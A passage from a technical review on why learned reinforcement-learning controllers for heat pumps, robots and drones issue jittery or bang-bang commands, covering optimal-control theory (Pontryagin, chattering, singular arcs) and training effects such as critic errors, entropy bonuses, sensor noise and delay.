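A simulated comparison from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology gave its controllers more freedom. Demirel, Ekin and colleagues, in *Advanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control in Residential Buildings*, tested four learning algorithms against MPC, PI, PID and a rule-based fuzzy controller. The heat pump accepted a new command every five minutes, from −1 for full cooling to 1 for full heating. The comfort reward was

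$$R = e^{-|T_{in} - T_{set}|}$$

where $T_{in}$ is the indoor temperature and $T_{set}$ the desired one. A perfect day of 288 steps would score 288. SAC reached 269.9, the MPC controller 266.9 and the PI controller 252.0. In some runs a second term charged for electricity in proportion to the size of the command, whether the heat pump was heating or cooling.

Neither term depends on how much the command changes. In this formula, switching from half-power heating to half-power cooling uses no more electricity than continuing to heat at half power, and the building model includes no delay or wear for the reversal. Demirel and colleagues report rewards and indoor temperatures but not how the commands changed over time, so the best-scoring policy may have run the heat pump steadily or reversed it many times a day.

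Field deployments have usually limited switching with fixed rules, such as the hourly setpoints in Indiana, the half-hourly commands in the Madrid house and the switching rule for chillers in the commercial cooling plants. These limits are sensible, but with them in place, field results can't show how often an unrestricted policy would switch. Simulations can. For example, the heat-pump study by Ahmed and colleagues counts compressor starts and puts a price on them.

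The field record is also short. Before the Indiana test, Mulayim and colleagues knew of only four peer-reviewed studies that had tested reinforcement learning in homes, for a total of 43 days. That is less than 1% of the life of a compressor that lasts 15 years.

### The source of the claim about component life

Papers on smoother policies often begin by saying that oscillating commands shorten the life of machines. Kwak and Hwang write that such oscillations can "dramatically reduce component lifespan and cause excessive wear", citing *Oscillating rolling element bearings* (2023), a review of bearing experiments by de la Presilla and others.

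A rolling bearing lets a shaft turn on balls or rollers. When the shaft only rocks back and forth, the same small areas of metal rub together repeatedly. The review describes two resulting kinds of damage, standstill marks and false brinelling, which leaves marks like the dents from a heavy load. Both can shorten the bearing's fatigue life and increase friction. The experiments range from single contacts to full-size bearings for wind turbines and aircraft. The damage correlates poorly with standard estimates of bearing life, so even a precise record of the movement would not be enough to predict a bearing's lifetime reliably.

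The review therefore supports the claim that small oscillations can damage bearings, but it does not establish that a lower smoothness score makes a robot last longer. A robot's motor and gearbox may absorb a rapid tremor before it reaches the joint's bearings, and the score gives extra weight to the high frequencies they are most likely to absorb. A slow rocking movement could have a low score and still damage a bearing.

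The claim fits Neuroflight's motors even less well. The motors took commands from 0 to 1, so they spun in only one direction and their bearings did not rock back and forth. Racing drones also normally have no gears between motor and propeller, so there are no gear teeth to knock together. The main danger was heat, and the measured current is better evidence of that than any study of bearings.

Wind-turbine blade bearings come closer to the conditions in the review, because they do rock. Wandel, Bartschat and colleagues write in *Wear Development in Oscillating Rolling Element Bearings* that frequent adjustment of the blades over a turbine's 20-year design life can cause wear and shorten the bearings' service life. They single out individual pitch control, which adjusts each blade separately. But these adjustments control power and reduce the loads on the turbine, so they are not jitter. A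 policy that moved the blades less might reduce bearing wear but increase the loads on other parts.

### How strong the evidence of wear is

| Study | Setting | Data on movement | Evidence of wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroflight, in Mysore and colleagues | Real drone | Command frequencies, current | Motors overheated; wear inferred |
| Kwak and Hwang | Simulated arms and legs | Smoothness score | Cited from bearing research |
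| Siraskar | Simulated valve | Ripples in the flow | Inferred from the ripples |
| Daoudi and colleagues | Real throttle valves | Oscillation of the plate | None |
| Mulayim and colleagues | Real house | Backup heater, one day each | None |
| Demirel and colleagues | Simulated house | None | None |

There is strong evidence that learned controllers can send needlessly rough commands. It covers several algorithms and kinds of machine, and in the most convincing cases a second policy did the same job with much less movement. The evidence does not show that every learned controller is rough, or rougher than the controller it replaces, and the throttle valve results are a reason not to assume so.

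The drone is the only case in the table where a learned controller's rough commands visibly strained real hardware. Its motors overheated, which can burn out a motor within a flight. But overheating is different from gradual wear, and nobody took the motors apart or ran them until they failed. For valves and compressors, the harm is inferred from how policies behave in simulation and what engineers know about packing, oil and metal. That is a reasonable basis for precaution, but too weak to estimate how many years a given policy would shorten the equipment's life.

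Better evidence can be gathered before machines wear out. The throttle-valve test bench read each plate's angle every 50 milliseconds, which is often enough to compare how far the plates moved under the different controllers. In Indiana, the existing data included readings every five minutes, which the team averaged into hourly values for training. Power readings every five minutes would show most compressor starts but miss the shortest stops.

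## When the reward itself makes extreme actions optimal

A policy sometimes jumps between extremes because its reward makes that optimal. In the 1950s, mathematicians studying how to bring a system to a target as fast as possible found that the best command is often at one of its limits the whole way. Such a goal doesn't penalize large commands. Many rewards in reinforcement learning don't either, so a well-trained policy will often tend towards this bang-bang control.

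### How the cost of a command shapes the best policy

Let $s$ be the plant's state, meaning the quantities that determine how it moves next, such as position and speed. Let $a$ be the command, scaled so that its limits are −1 and 1. Suppose the command enters the dynamics linearly:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = f(s) + g(s)\,a, \qquad |a| \le 1$$

Here $f(s)$ is how the state changes when the command is zero, and $g(s)$ is how strongly each unit of command changes it. A force on a mass and a torque on a robot joint both fit this form. The aim is to maximise

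$$\int_0^T \big[\,r(s) - c(a)\,\big]\,dt$$

where $r(s)$ rewards good states and $c(a)$ charges for the command.

The difficulty is that a command given now affects every later reward. Pontryagin's maximum principle, which the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues developed in the 1950s, turns the problem into a separate choice at each moment. It attaches a price to every quantity in the state. Together these prices form the costate $p$. Each price is the rate at which the total future reward would rise if that quantity were slightly larger now. The Hamiltonian $H$ adds the net reward of the present moment to the value, at these prices, of the way the state is changing:

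$$H = r(s) - c(a) + p^{T}\big(f(s) + g(s)\,a\big)$$

Along the best path, the command $a$ maximizes $H$ at each moment. Finding $p$ is usually hard, but we can work out the form of the best command without it. Only two terms of $H$ contain $a$. They are $-c(a)$ and $\varphi a$, where $\varphi = p^{T}g(s)$ is the value of one unit of command. Control theorists call $\varphi$ the switching function.

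Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, apply the principle to three kinds of cost:

| Cost $c(a)$ | Best command | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 if $\varphi > 0$, −1 if $\varphi < 0$ | Bang-bang |
| $\lvert a\rvert$ | 1 if $\varphi > 1$, −1 if $\varphi < -1$, otherwise 0 | Bang-off-bang |
| $a^2$ | $\varphi/2$, cut off at −1 and 1 | Generally intermediate |

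With no penalty on the action, $H$ is a straight line in $a$, so it is highest at one end of the action's range. The best command is therefore a push at full strength, even if a push is worth almost nothing.

With a penalty of $|a|$, each unit of command adds 1 to the penalty, so the best command is zero if a unit is worth less than 1 and the maximum if it is worth more. With a penalty of $a^2$, each further increase in the command adds more to the penalty than the last, so the best command is the one where the extra penalty per unit, $2a$, equals the extra value per unit, $\varphi$.

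None of this depends on $r(s)$. A reward for tracking a valve's target, walking fast or keeping a room warm leads to the result in the first row of the table if it doesn't penalize the command.

### Moving a mass by one metre

A 1-kilogram mass starts at rest and must come to rest one metre away, using a force of at most 1 newton. Liberzon, in the textbook *Calculus of Variations and Optimal Control*, solves the minimum-time version as the problem of parking a car. The sign of the costate for velocity, which measures how a small change in velocity affects the minimum time, sets the direction of the optimal force. This costate is a linear function of time, so it changes sign at most once, and the force switches direction at most once. Romano and Curti (2019), in *Analytic Solution of the Time-Optimal Control of a Double Integrator*, give the solution step by step for any starting position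 and velocity.

The fastest way to make the one-metre move is to accelerate at full force for one second and then brake at full force for one second, covering half a metre in each. The force is at full strength for the whole 2 seconds, so $\int a^2\,dt = 2$.

Now suppose the reward subtracts $a^2$ per second as well as 1 per second for time. The best command is $\varphi/2$, which falls linearly from 1 to −1. This moves the mass $T^2/6$ metres in $T$ seconds, so the 1-metre move takes $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$ seconds, and $\int a^2\,dt = T/3 \approx 0.82$. No other move of that duration has a lower $\int a^2\,dt$. A slower move could have a lower value, but in a faster one the linear command would exceed the force limit.

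If the penalty is $|a|$ instead, the best motion is to push at full force for 0.58 seconds, coast for 1.15 seconds and brake at full force for 0.58 seconds.

| Charge per second | Duration (s) | $\int a^2\,dt$ | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 |
| $1 + \lvert a\rvert$ | 2.31 | 1.15 | 4 |
| $1 + a^2$ | 2.45 | 0.82 | 4 |

If an electric motor supplies the force, the heat produced in its windings is proportional to $\int a^2\,dt$. The fastest motion takes 0.45 seconds less than the slowest but produces almost two and a half times as much heat. It is still the only optimal motion when the reward depends on speed alone.

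### Charging for size does not charge for change

The total variation, shown in the last column of the table, is 4 for all three motions, because in each the force rises from 0 to 1, falls to −1 and returns to 0. Penalizing the size of the command reduced the heat by more than half but did not reduce the total variation.

The motion with the least total variation is a weaker version of bang-bang control. For a move of 2.45 seconds, it applies two thirds of full force in one direction for half the time, then the same force in the other direction. Its total variation is 2.67, but its $\int a^2\,dt$ is 1.09, a third more than that of the straight-line command. An engineer who wants to protect a motor's windings should therefore penalize $\int a^2\,dt$, while one who wants to limit a valve's travel should penalize total variation.

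The $a^2$ penalty discourages jumps indirectly. In the ideal solution the command follows $\varphi/2$, and $\varphi$ changes continuously, so the command jumps only at the start and the end. But the penalty does little to prevent a learned policy from departing from that solution. Suppose the policy sends 50 commands a second, alternately 0.05 above and 0.05 below the straight line. This jitter raises $\int a^2\,dt$ by less than 1% and makes the speed of the mass wobble by about a millimetre a second, but it raises the command's total variation from 4 to about 14.

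A penalty on $|a|$ makes jumps part of the optimal solution. *Maximum-Hands-Off Control and L1 Optimality* (2013) proves that, under certain conditions, this penalty keeps the command at zero for as much of the time as possible, and notes that the command then "abruptly changes its values" between zero and the limits. For a class of linear plants, *Maximum Hands-Off Control* (2014) shows that the command never switches directly from one limit to the other and that the number of switches is bounded. Keeping the command at zero suits a spacecraft that needs to save fuel, but each period at zero makes a compressor stop and then restart.

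The reward for the simulated heat pump from Karlsruhe penalized $|a|$, so an hour at half power incurred the same penalty as half an hour at full power and half an hour off. With a penalty on $a^2$, the steady hour would incur half the penalty of the on-off hour.

However, an $|a|$ penalty does not guarantee bang-off-bang control. *Characterization of maximum hands-off control* (2016) gives a counterexample in which the best command is not confined to zero and the limits. This can happen with the unit mass when it is already drifting towards its target with time to spare. It then only has to lose its speed, and braking gently for a long time incurs the same total penalty as braking hard for a short time. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) likewise says that minimising fuel and maximising the time at zero give the same answer only under assumptions about the plant.

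### Singular arcs and chattering

The table of best commands does not cover the case where there is no cost and $\varphi$ is exactly zero. $H$ then does not depend on the command, so the principle does not determine which command is best. This does not matter if $\varphi$ only passes through zero as it changes sign. If $\varphi$ stays at zero for a while, that part of the path is a singular arc, and the best command there may be intermediate.

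In an example from Liberzon, a point approaches its target at a speed that drops if it strays sideways, and the command controls only the sideways motion. The point arrives soonest if the command stays at zero throughout, rather than at either of its limits.

Singular arcs also arise in ordinary heating. Suppose the reward for a room is minus the squared difference from 21 °C, with no penalty for using power, and the heater can run at any level. While the room is cold, extra heat is valuable and full power is best. At 21 °C, slightly more heat is as bad as slightly less, so the marginal value of heat is zero. The best command is whatever level holds the temperature, perhaps half power. A reward that does not penalise commands can therefore still favour a steady intermediate command once the plant has reached its target.

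Liberzon proves that singular arcs cannot occur in minimum-time problems with a linear plant that each actuator can control alone. Seyde and colleagues make the broader claim that a controllable linear plant is enough to rule them out. The heated room is a counterexample. It is linear and controllable but has a singular arc, because the goal is to stay at a temperature instead of reaching it quickly.

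If the heater can only be on or off, it has to approximate half power by switching. The room temperature then zigzags around 21 °C, and the height of the zigzag is proportional to the time between switches. Halving that time cuts the squared error to a quarter. Under this reward, faster switching is always a little better, so in theory the heater should switch infinitely often, which control theorists call chattering. The comfort bands in the Madrid house's reward remove the incentive to switch faster as long as the zigzag stays within the band.

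Chattering can be optimal even when intermediate commands are available. In Fuller's problem, the unit mass must again come to rest at a target, but the penalty is the integral of its squared distance from the target instead of the time taken. Liberzon reports that the best command is bang-bang with infinitely many switches, at intervals that shrink geometrically.

For a mass that starts at rest one metre from the target, the switching rule Liberzon gives is to push for 1.03 seconds, then brake for 1.28 seconds. During the braking, the mass overshoots the target by about 6 centimetres and starts back towards it. The next intervals last 0.31, 0.07 and 0.02 seconds, each about a quarter as long as the one before. The infinite series of switches ends after 2.7 seconds.

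This case is not unusual, because squared error is one of the most common rewards for tracking. Liberzon adds that if the penalty is the distance raised to a power $\nu$, the best command switches at most once for $\nu$ up to about 0.35 and infinitely often above that. *Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation controls* (Caponigro, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2013) cites a proof that chattering problems are common and do not depend on a special symmetry. *Geometric Optimal Control and Applications to Aerospace* (2017) describes chattering around singular arcs and mentions examples from astronautics, robotics and economics.

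Caponigro and colleagues also show that adding a penalty of $\varepsilon$ times the command's total variation removes this behaviour. For any positive $\varepsilon$, infinitely many switches would make this penalty infinite, so the best command switches a finite number of times. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the original objective approaches its minimum, and for problems like Fuller's the gap shrinks almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$. A very small penalty on changes in the command therefore prevents infinite switching, which a penalty on the command's size is not designed to do, with almost no loss in task performance.

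### What changes when commands come at fixed intervals

A digital controller holds each command until the next one, so it cannot switch infinitely fast. At 50 commands a second, it can follow the solution to Fuller's problem for only four or five switches, because the remaining intervals between switches are shorter than the time between commands. But a policy can still switch at every command, which may be far more often than the equipment can tolerate.

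Holding each command constant over an interval also weakens the mathematical case for extreme commands. According to *Pontryagin maximum principle for optimal sampled-data control problems* (Bourdin and Trélat, 2015), the condition for the best command then applies to an average over each interval, not to every moment. An intermediate command can therefore be best even when the only goal is to finish quickly.

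Suppose the force on the mass can change only every 0.4 seconds. The ideal moment to switch, after one second, falls in the middle of the third interval. The mass can travel at most 0.96 metres in five intervals and still come to rest, with forces of 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1. A controller limited to the extreme forces, 1 and −1, could not bring the mass to rest after five intervals, because five such forces cannot add up to zero.

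These effects fade as the intervals between commands shrink. *Convergence in nonlinear optimal sampled-data control problems* (2023) proves that, under suitable assumptions, the best path with held commands then approaches the best continuous one. Seyde and colleagues studied simulated robots that receive 40 to 100 commands a second, which the researchers consider fast enough for the continuous theory to be a good approximation.

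### Policies that can choose only extremes

Seyde and colleagues wanted to explain why trained policies so often choose commands at the limits of the allowed range. Policies for continuous commands usually output a Gaussian, a bell curve from which the algorithm draws each command. The researchers replaced the Gaussian with a Bernoulli distribution, which works like a weighted coin toss for each actuator. The network learns the weights, but every command is at full strength in one direction or the other.

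They made this change in PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2. MPO, like SAC, learns from stored experience, and its training method works with coin tosses without modification. DreamerV2 learns a model of the task from images and trains the policy on imagined experience. The tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulated bodies that includes a walker, a cheetah, a dog, a humanoid and a pole balanced on a cart.

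The policies restricted to extreme actions generally scored about as well as the Gaussian ones, with some exceptions. When force was penalized in the task of swinging up a pole and balancing it, the restricted policy swung the pole up but kept incurring the penalty for full force while balancing it. On both pole tasks, SAC did worse with the restriction, and DreamerV2 did poorly on a task that involves spinning an object with a finger.

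Seyde and colleagues then sorted the commands of unrestricted Gaussian policies trained with MPO into 11 bins over 1,000 steps. On the finger, walker and four-legged robot tasks, the commands were concentrated in the outermost bins. On the pole task, the policy used extreme commands for the swing-up and commands near zero for balancing. On the humanoid, the pattern varied between actuators and between training runs.

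Exploration could also explain the similar scores. Extreme commands move a body around more, so a policy restricted to them may discover good behaviour sooner, which could make up for its cruder control. To separate the two effects, Seyde and colleagues trained new policies to imitate a trained Gaussian policy, which removed the need to explore. Some imitators were Gaussian, while others could use only extreme commands and learned from the teacher's commands rounded to the nearer limit. The two kinds did about equally well on every task except the humanoid, so rounding the commands did little harm, at least as measured by task score.

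To test robustness, Seyde and colleagues trained restricted and Gaussian policies on bodies with altered mass, shape, friction or damping. They also took policies trained under ideal conditions and degraded their sensor readings, which arrived six steps late, carried noise, or had a 5% chance of freezing or dropping to zero for five steps. In another test, they cut the command rate to between a tenth and a quarter of its normal value. The two kinds of policy were about equally robust in all of these tests.

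Seyde and colleagues suggest that the inertia of the robot's body smooths out the jumps in the command. That would explain the good scores, but on a real robot the motors and gears have to do the smoothing, and the simulation didn't model their heat or wear.

### Later experiments

In *Growing Q-Networks*, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the advantage of extreme commands early in training without ending up with a bang-bang controller. Their method estimates the value of a few fixed command levels for each actuator and picks the best. It starts with only the two extremes and later adds levels in between, up to nine in total. On tasks with a penalty on $a^2$, it reached better final scores than a version that kept only two levels and explored better than one that had nine from the start. Training with the penalty made its commands noticeably smoother and its performance on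 the original task only slightly worse.

The same paper found that extreme actions work badly on a simulated Sawyer robot arm, where the command sets a velocity instead of a force. A jump in force changes the arm's speed gradually, but a jump in commanded velocity changes the target speed at once, so there is less smoothing. Policies that began with only the extremes did poorly until finer levels became available, and a version that grew from 9 to 65 levels did better than one that stayed at 9.

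*Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) provides a more recent comparison on eight tasks. MPO restricted to extreme actions still had the best average score on both walker tasks, with 738 points against 713 for SGQN on the running task. It was well behind on others, with 485 against 715 for a swimming fish and 648 against 788 for the cheetah. The algorithms differ in much more than their command levels, so these gaps do not show that the restriction to extremes caused the lower scores.

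Nooranbakht and colleagues also report the values their method learned for each of nine command levels. On a typical actuator, the values of the best and worst levels differed by only 0.5% to 2.9%. These are averages over many states, and the differences in any one state may be larger. Still, they suggest that the reward often favors one level only slightly over another, so a modest penalty could change which level is best.

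### What a good score for extreme commands shows

The experiments in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* do not show that robots need extreme commands, or that using them has no drawbacks. Of the eight main tasks, only the pole swing-up and the walking humanoid penalized the size of the command, and none penalized changes in it. On the other six, the theory predicts that extreme commands will be optimal or close to it, so a good score there shows that the benchmark does not penalize extremes. Seyde and colleagues draw a similar lesson for benchmark design, and they report that penalizing the size or change of commands made bang-bang behaviour less common.

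Even when only extreme commands are optimal in theory, a policy can score nearly as well with mostly intermediate ones. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, trained SAC on the unit-mass problem with a reward for speed, where intermediate commands are never optimal. Over ten training runs, the policy took an average of 31.6 steps to reach the target, about 4% more than the 30.3 taken by a bang-bang reference controller. Only 32% of the policy's commands were within a tenth of a limit.

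Shamass expected SAC to have trouble reaching the limits, so he added a training term that pushed commands towards them. In one version, 99% of commands were then near a limit, but the policy reached the target in only 2% of trials because it had not learned when to switch between the limits.

Extreme commands are also not enough to show that the reward makes them optimal. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, used PPO to train a simulated pair of legs driven by 80 muscles to walk. With a standard Gaussian policy, 89% of muscle commands were within 5% of a limit, compared with 15% for a policy using a Beta distribution, which lies entirely within the permitted range. The Beta policy achieved a slightly higher return under the same reward, so the reward cannot have required the extremes.

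He and colleagues trace much of the effect to the entropy bonus, which SAC uses and PPO often does too. Many versions of PPO calculate the bonus before clipping the command to the permitted range. A wider bell curve of possible commands then earns a larger bonus even if most of it lies outside the range, where every value is clipped to the limit. The bonus also doesn't keep the centre of the curve inside the range. In the standard policy, 82% of the centres were outside it, so removing the randomness would still have left most commands at a limit.

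In a further test, they used a smooth cut-off instead of a hard one and varied only the bonus. With the usual bonus, 71% of commands were near a limit. The share was 19% when they calculated the bonus on the command the muscle actually received, and 30% with no bonus. Both alternatives earned a higher return than the usual bonus.

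## When training produces oscillation the reward does not call for

A policy can also oscillate when its reward favours a steady command. Mysore and colleagues showed this with a simple task in which a point on a line has to reach a target. Each command is added directly to the point's position, with no inertia, delay or noise. The policy observes only the error, the distance from the point to the target. The best command equals the error and removes it in one step.

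Suppose commands can range from −1 to 1 and the error is 0.3. A command of 0.3 brings the point to the target, and commands of zero keep it there. A policy that sends only 1 or −1 overshoots to an error of −0.7, then alternates between 0.3 and −0.7. Its average absolute error is 0.5, and the total variation of its commands grows by 2 at every step. Any reward that falls as the absolute error grows is higher for the policy that stops at the target. Yet the policies that Mysore and colleagues trained, with TD3 and other algorithms, behaved more like the one that alternates.

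Extreme commands are sometimes correct in this task. For example, starting from an error of 5.3, full strength is right for the first five steps and wrong at the sixth. A policy that has learned to push hard towards the target therefore acts correctly for most of a long approach, but fails when it should settle.

### Steep responses

Suppose the policy sends the command $a = k e$, where $e$ is the error and $k$ is the slope of its response. The next error is $(1-k)e$. With the ideal slope, $k = 1$, the error is gone after one step. With $k = 1.5$, it changes sign and halves at each step, so the oscillation dies out. With $k = 2$, only twice the ideal slope, it changes sign at each step but keeps its size, so the oscillation is permanent. Above 2, the oscillation grows until the commands reach their limits. At $k = 10$, for example, an error of 0.3 would produce a command of 3, which a limit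 of ±1 cuts to 1, and the error then alternates between 0.3 and −0.7.

Real policies have many inputs and outputs, so the single slope becomes a matrix, the policy's Jacobian $J$. Each entry gives the change in one command per unit change in one observed quantity. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) trained simulated humanoids to imitate recorded human movement. Policies trained in the usual way tend to produce high-frequency commands even when the motion to be copied is natural, which Xie and colleagues attribute to oversensitivity to small changes in the input. Penalizing the size of $J$ during training removed much of the high-frequency content, which supports their explanation.

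### Errors in the learned value function

DDPG, TD3 and SAC train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after sending command $a$ in state $s$. Training adjusts the policy's command to raise $Q$, so errors in the estimate can become errors in the command.

Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, derive how the shape of $Q$ sets the slope of the policy. If the best command $a^*(s)$ lies between the limits, $\partial Q/\partial a = 0$ there. This has to stay true as the state changes, so its derivative with respect to $s$ is also zero:

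$$\frac{\partial^2 Q}{\partial s\,\partial a} + \frac{\partial^2 Q}{\partial a^2}\,\frac{da^*}{ds} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{da^*}{ds} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 Q}{\partial a^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 Q}{\partial s\,\partial a}$$

The second derivative in brackets measures how sharply $Q$ peaks at the best command. If the peak is nearly flat, this derivative is close to zero and its inverse is large, so a small error elsewhere in $Q$ can make the policy very steep.

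Suppose that in the tracking task the true value of a command is $-c(e-a)^2$, and that the critic adds an error of $0.02\,a\sin(100e)$, which never exceeds 0.02. The command that maximizes the estimate is

$$a^* = e + \frac{0.01}{c}\sin(100e)$$

The command is wrong by at most 0.01 when $c = 1$, but can be wrong by 1 when $c = 0.01$. At the smaller value, a change of 0.03 in the error can swing the command from one limit almost to the other. Each wrong command lowers the return less when the peak is flatter, so the problem may be hard to detect from the return.

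Sending commands faster probably flattens the peak, because each command has less time to affect the plant. This would explain why Mysore and colleagues found that networks were more prone to produce rough commands when they acted much faster than the plant could respond.

To test their account, Lee and colleagues changed how TD3's critic was trained and left the policy's update rule alone. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the smoothness score fell from 2.7 to 0.95 (lower is smoother) and the return rose slightly, so the critic caused much of the roughness. The formula explains only part of the behaviour, because it requires $Q$ to have a proper peak. On five of the six tasks, the ordinary critics had the necessary curvature in only 14% to 47% of the states visited.

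Lee and colleagues also compared the direction in which the critic pushed the command at successive steps. On Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole and balances it, the direction reversed in 25% of steps before the change and 2% after it. This count is weaker evidence than the first experiment because the push is close to zero near a peak, so its direction can reverse without much effect on the policy.

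A critic can be accurate and still fail to discourage jitter. In *ZAPS-DA*, Shamass (2026) trained policies to drive simulated cars and noted that a car's inertia smooths its steering. Smooth and jittery commands with the same average therefore produce almost the same motion and have almost equal values. Shamass calls this a structural blind spot in the critic, but if the returns really are equal, the critic is right and the reward does not distinguish smooth commands from jittery ones.

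PPO does not adjust its policy by following the slope of $Q$, so its roughness needs at least a partly different explanation.

### Early habits, exploration noise and command limits

Mysore and colleagues suspect that a controller that learns to oscillate early in training can get stuck doing so. The tracking task shows how this could happen. Starting from an error of 0.3, every slope above about 3.3 produces the same cycle between 0.3 and −0.7, because every command exceeds the limits and is cut to the same size. Reducing the slope from 10 to 9 therefore changes nothing, and nothing in training indicates that a gentler response would be better.

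Many policies keep their commands within limits by passing the network's raw output $u$ through the function $a = \tanh(u)$, which levels off at −1 and 1. Its slope, $1 - a^2$, scales every correction that reaches the network from the critic, as Shamass notes in the study of SAC and the unit mass. The slope is 0.19 at a command of 0.9 and 0.02 at 0.99, so a policy near a limit receives only weak corrections.

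Such a policy also never tries the moderate command that would do better. Algorithms explore by adding random noise, often before the tanh. According to *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL* (2019), a large raw output $u$ makes this noise almost useless. Noise of ±1 moves the command between −0.76 and 0.76 at $u = 0$, but only between 0.9993 and 0.99999 at $u = 5$.

Policies can escape these traps. Kwak and Hwang further trained SAC policies that had already finished training, adding a term that favours consistent commands. The smoothness score, where lower is smoother, fell by 15% on average across four tasks, with little change in return. In four of six cases tested by Ahn and colleagues, a smoothing penalty that rose from zero throughout training produced policies about as smooth as the full penalty applied from the start. Early roughness evidently did not prevent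 a smooth result, although in both studies it took an added incentive to achieve one.

Exploration noise may also teach a policy to jitter directly. Xie and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each command, 30 times a second, so even a perfectly steady policy would have sent commands that typically differed by 0.14 from one step to the next. Some of these random jumps happen to precede high rewards, and PPO then makes them more likely. The jumps it reinforces differ between neighbouring states, which could make the policy's response jagged.

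By contrast, Mysore and colleagues found that PPO and SAC, which choose commands at random during training, often gave smoother policies than DDPG and TD3. They suspect that the randomness helped by improving exploration. Both effects could be real. A policy that must succeed despite random disturbances to its commands cannot depend on very precise ones, but it can still learn to repeat random commands that happened to precede high reward. Neither paper isolates the effect of the noise.

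The limits and the noise also interact through the entropy bonus. He and colleagues found that their muscle-driven walker spent most of its time at the limits. They first looked for a physical cause by removing the simulated delay in the muscles' response to commands and, separately, by making muscles switch on and off equally fast. Neither change made much difference, but changing how they calculated the bonus did.

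### Sensor noise

A steep policy does more harm when its observations are noisy. Suppose the policy receives $o = s + \epsilon$, the true state plus sensor noise, and sends $a = \mu(o)$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = J(o)\,\frac{do}{dt} = J(o)\,\frac{ds}{dt} + J(o)\,\frac{d\epsilon}{dt}$$

The first term is the policy's response to real motion of the plant. The second is its response to changes in the noise, which never serves the task. Ahn and colleagues, who use this decomposition, turn it into a bound:

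$$\left\|\frac{da}{dt}\right\| \le \left\|J(o)\,\frac{ds}{dt}\right\| + \|J(o)\|\,\left\|\frac{d\epsilon}{dt}\right\|$$

The first term depends only on how steep the policy is in the direction the plant is moving, which is a matter of temporal smoothness. The second depends on the policy's greatest steepness in any direction, because noise can point in any direction. This is a matter of spatial smoothness.

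The two terms depend on each other in a working controller, because a jittery command moves the plant, which changes $s$ and therefore the next command. The two-command policy in the tracking task oscillates this way even without sensor noise.

The command rate affects how much of the change between commands comes from the state and how much from sensor noise. If a state moves at 1 unit a second and the sensor's readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, then at 10 commands a second the state changes by 0.1 between commands and the noise typically changes by 0.014. At 100 commands a second, the state changes by only 0.01 but the noise still typically changes by 0.014, so most of the movement in the command comes from the sensor noise.

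Ahn and colleagues added noise to the observations of policies they had already trained. With noise of up to a tenth of each reading's normal standard deviation, SAC's smoothness score on Hopper, where higher means less smooth, rose by 46%, from 1.51 to 2.20. Its return fell by only 1%, so an engineer watching only the return would have missed the loss of smoothness. With five times as much noise, the return fell by more than half.

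### Delay and differences between simulator and machine

Even the ideal policy for the tracking task oscillates if its commands take effect one step late. The next error is then the current error minus the previous command. Starting from 0.3, with no command on its way, the errors are

$$0.3,\quad 0.3,\quad 0,\quad -0.3,\quad -0.3,\quad 0,\quad 0.3,\ \dots$$

and the cycle never ends. The policy corrects the same error twice, because it does not take account of the correction already on its way. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) gives the general remedy: with a delay of $k$ steps, the policy's input must include the last $k$ commands. In the tracking task, a policy that subtracts the pending command from the error removes the error in two steps. One that sends only a quarter of the error also settles, more slowly but without needing to observe the pending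 command.

Policies often train with no delay between measurement and command. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that many simulators pause the physics while the policy computes its command, whereas a real robot keeps moving, so the command is based on an out-of-date measurement. Simulators also tend to treat joints as ideal sources of torque. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) lists what this leaves out, including friction, backlash, flexible transmissions and electrical delay.

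The drone experiments by Mysore and colleagues give an idea of the combined effect. From simulation to flight, the PID controller's smoothness score rose by a factor of 1.4, while the score for policies trained only for temporal smoothness rose by a factor of about 20, from 0.00006 to 0.0011. Differences between the recordings could explain part of any increase, but they would presumably have affected the PID controller as well. The experiment does not separate the effects of sensor noise, delay and errors in the simulated motors.

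The gap between simulation and the real robot can make a controller fail at its task as well as make its commands jittery. Ahn and colleagues used ordinary PPO to train a robot arm to reach for targets. The arm came within 10 centimetres of the target in every simulated trial, but in only 8% of trials on the real robot.

### Does the choice of algorithm decide the matter?

In the tests by Mysore and colleagues described earlier, SAC was much smoother than DDPG and TD3 on the pendulum and landing tasks, but slightly rougher than TD3 on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target. On Ant, a four-legged robot, DDPG was the smoothest of four algorithms, but it had barely learned to walk, earning 225 points while the others earned more than 3,000.

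More recent studies have repeated such comparisons with ordinary versions of the algorithms. Scores in the table below are comparable only within the same row and study, and lower scores mean smoother control.

| Task | PPO / SAC, Kwak and Hwang | PPO / SAC, Ahn and colleagues | TD3 / SAC, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.50 / 1.72 | 1.46 / 2.29 | 2.04 / 1.94 |
| Hopper | 1.71 / 0.86 | 1.16 / 1.51 | 2.72 / 0.77 |
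| LunarLander | 0.31 / 0.29 | 0.21 / 0.42 | 1.81 / 0.43 |
| Pendulum | 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.47 / 0.98 | 1.59 / 0.55 |
| Walker | 1.76 / 0.82 | 1.68 / 1.27 | 1.99 / 0.75 |

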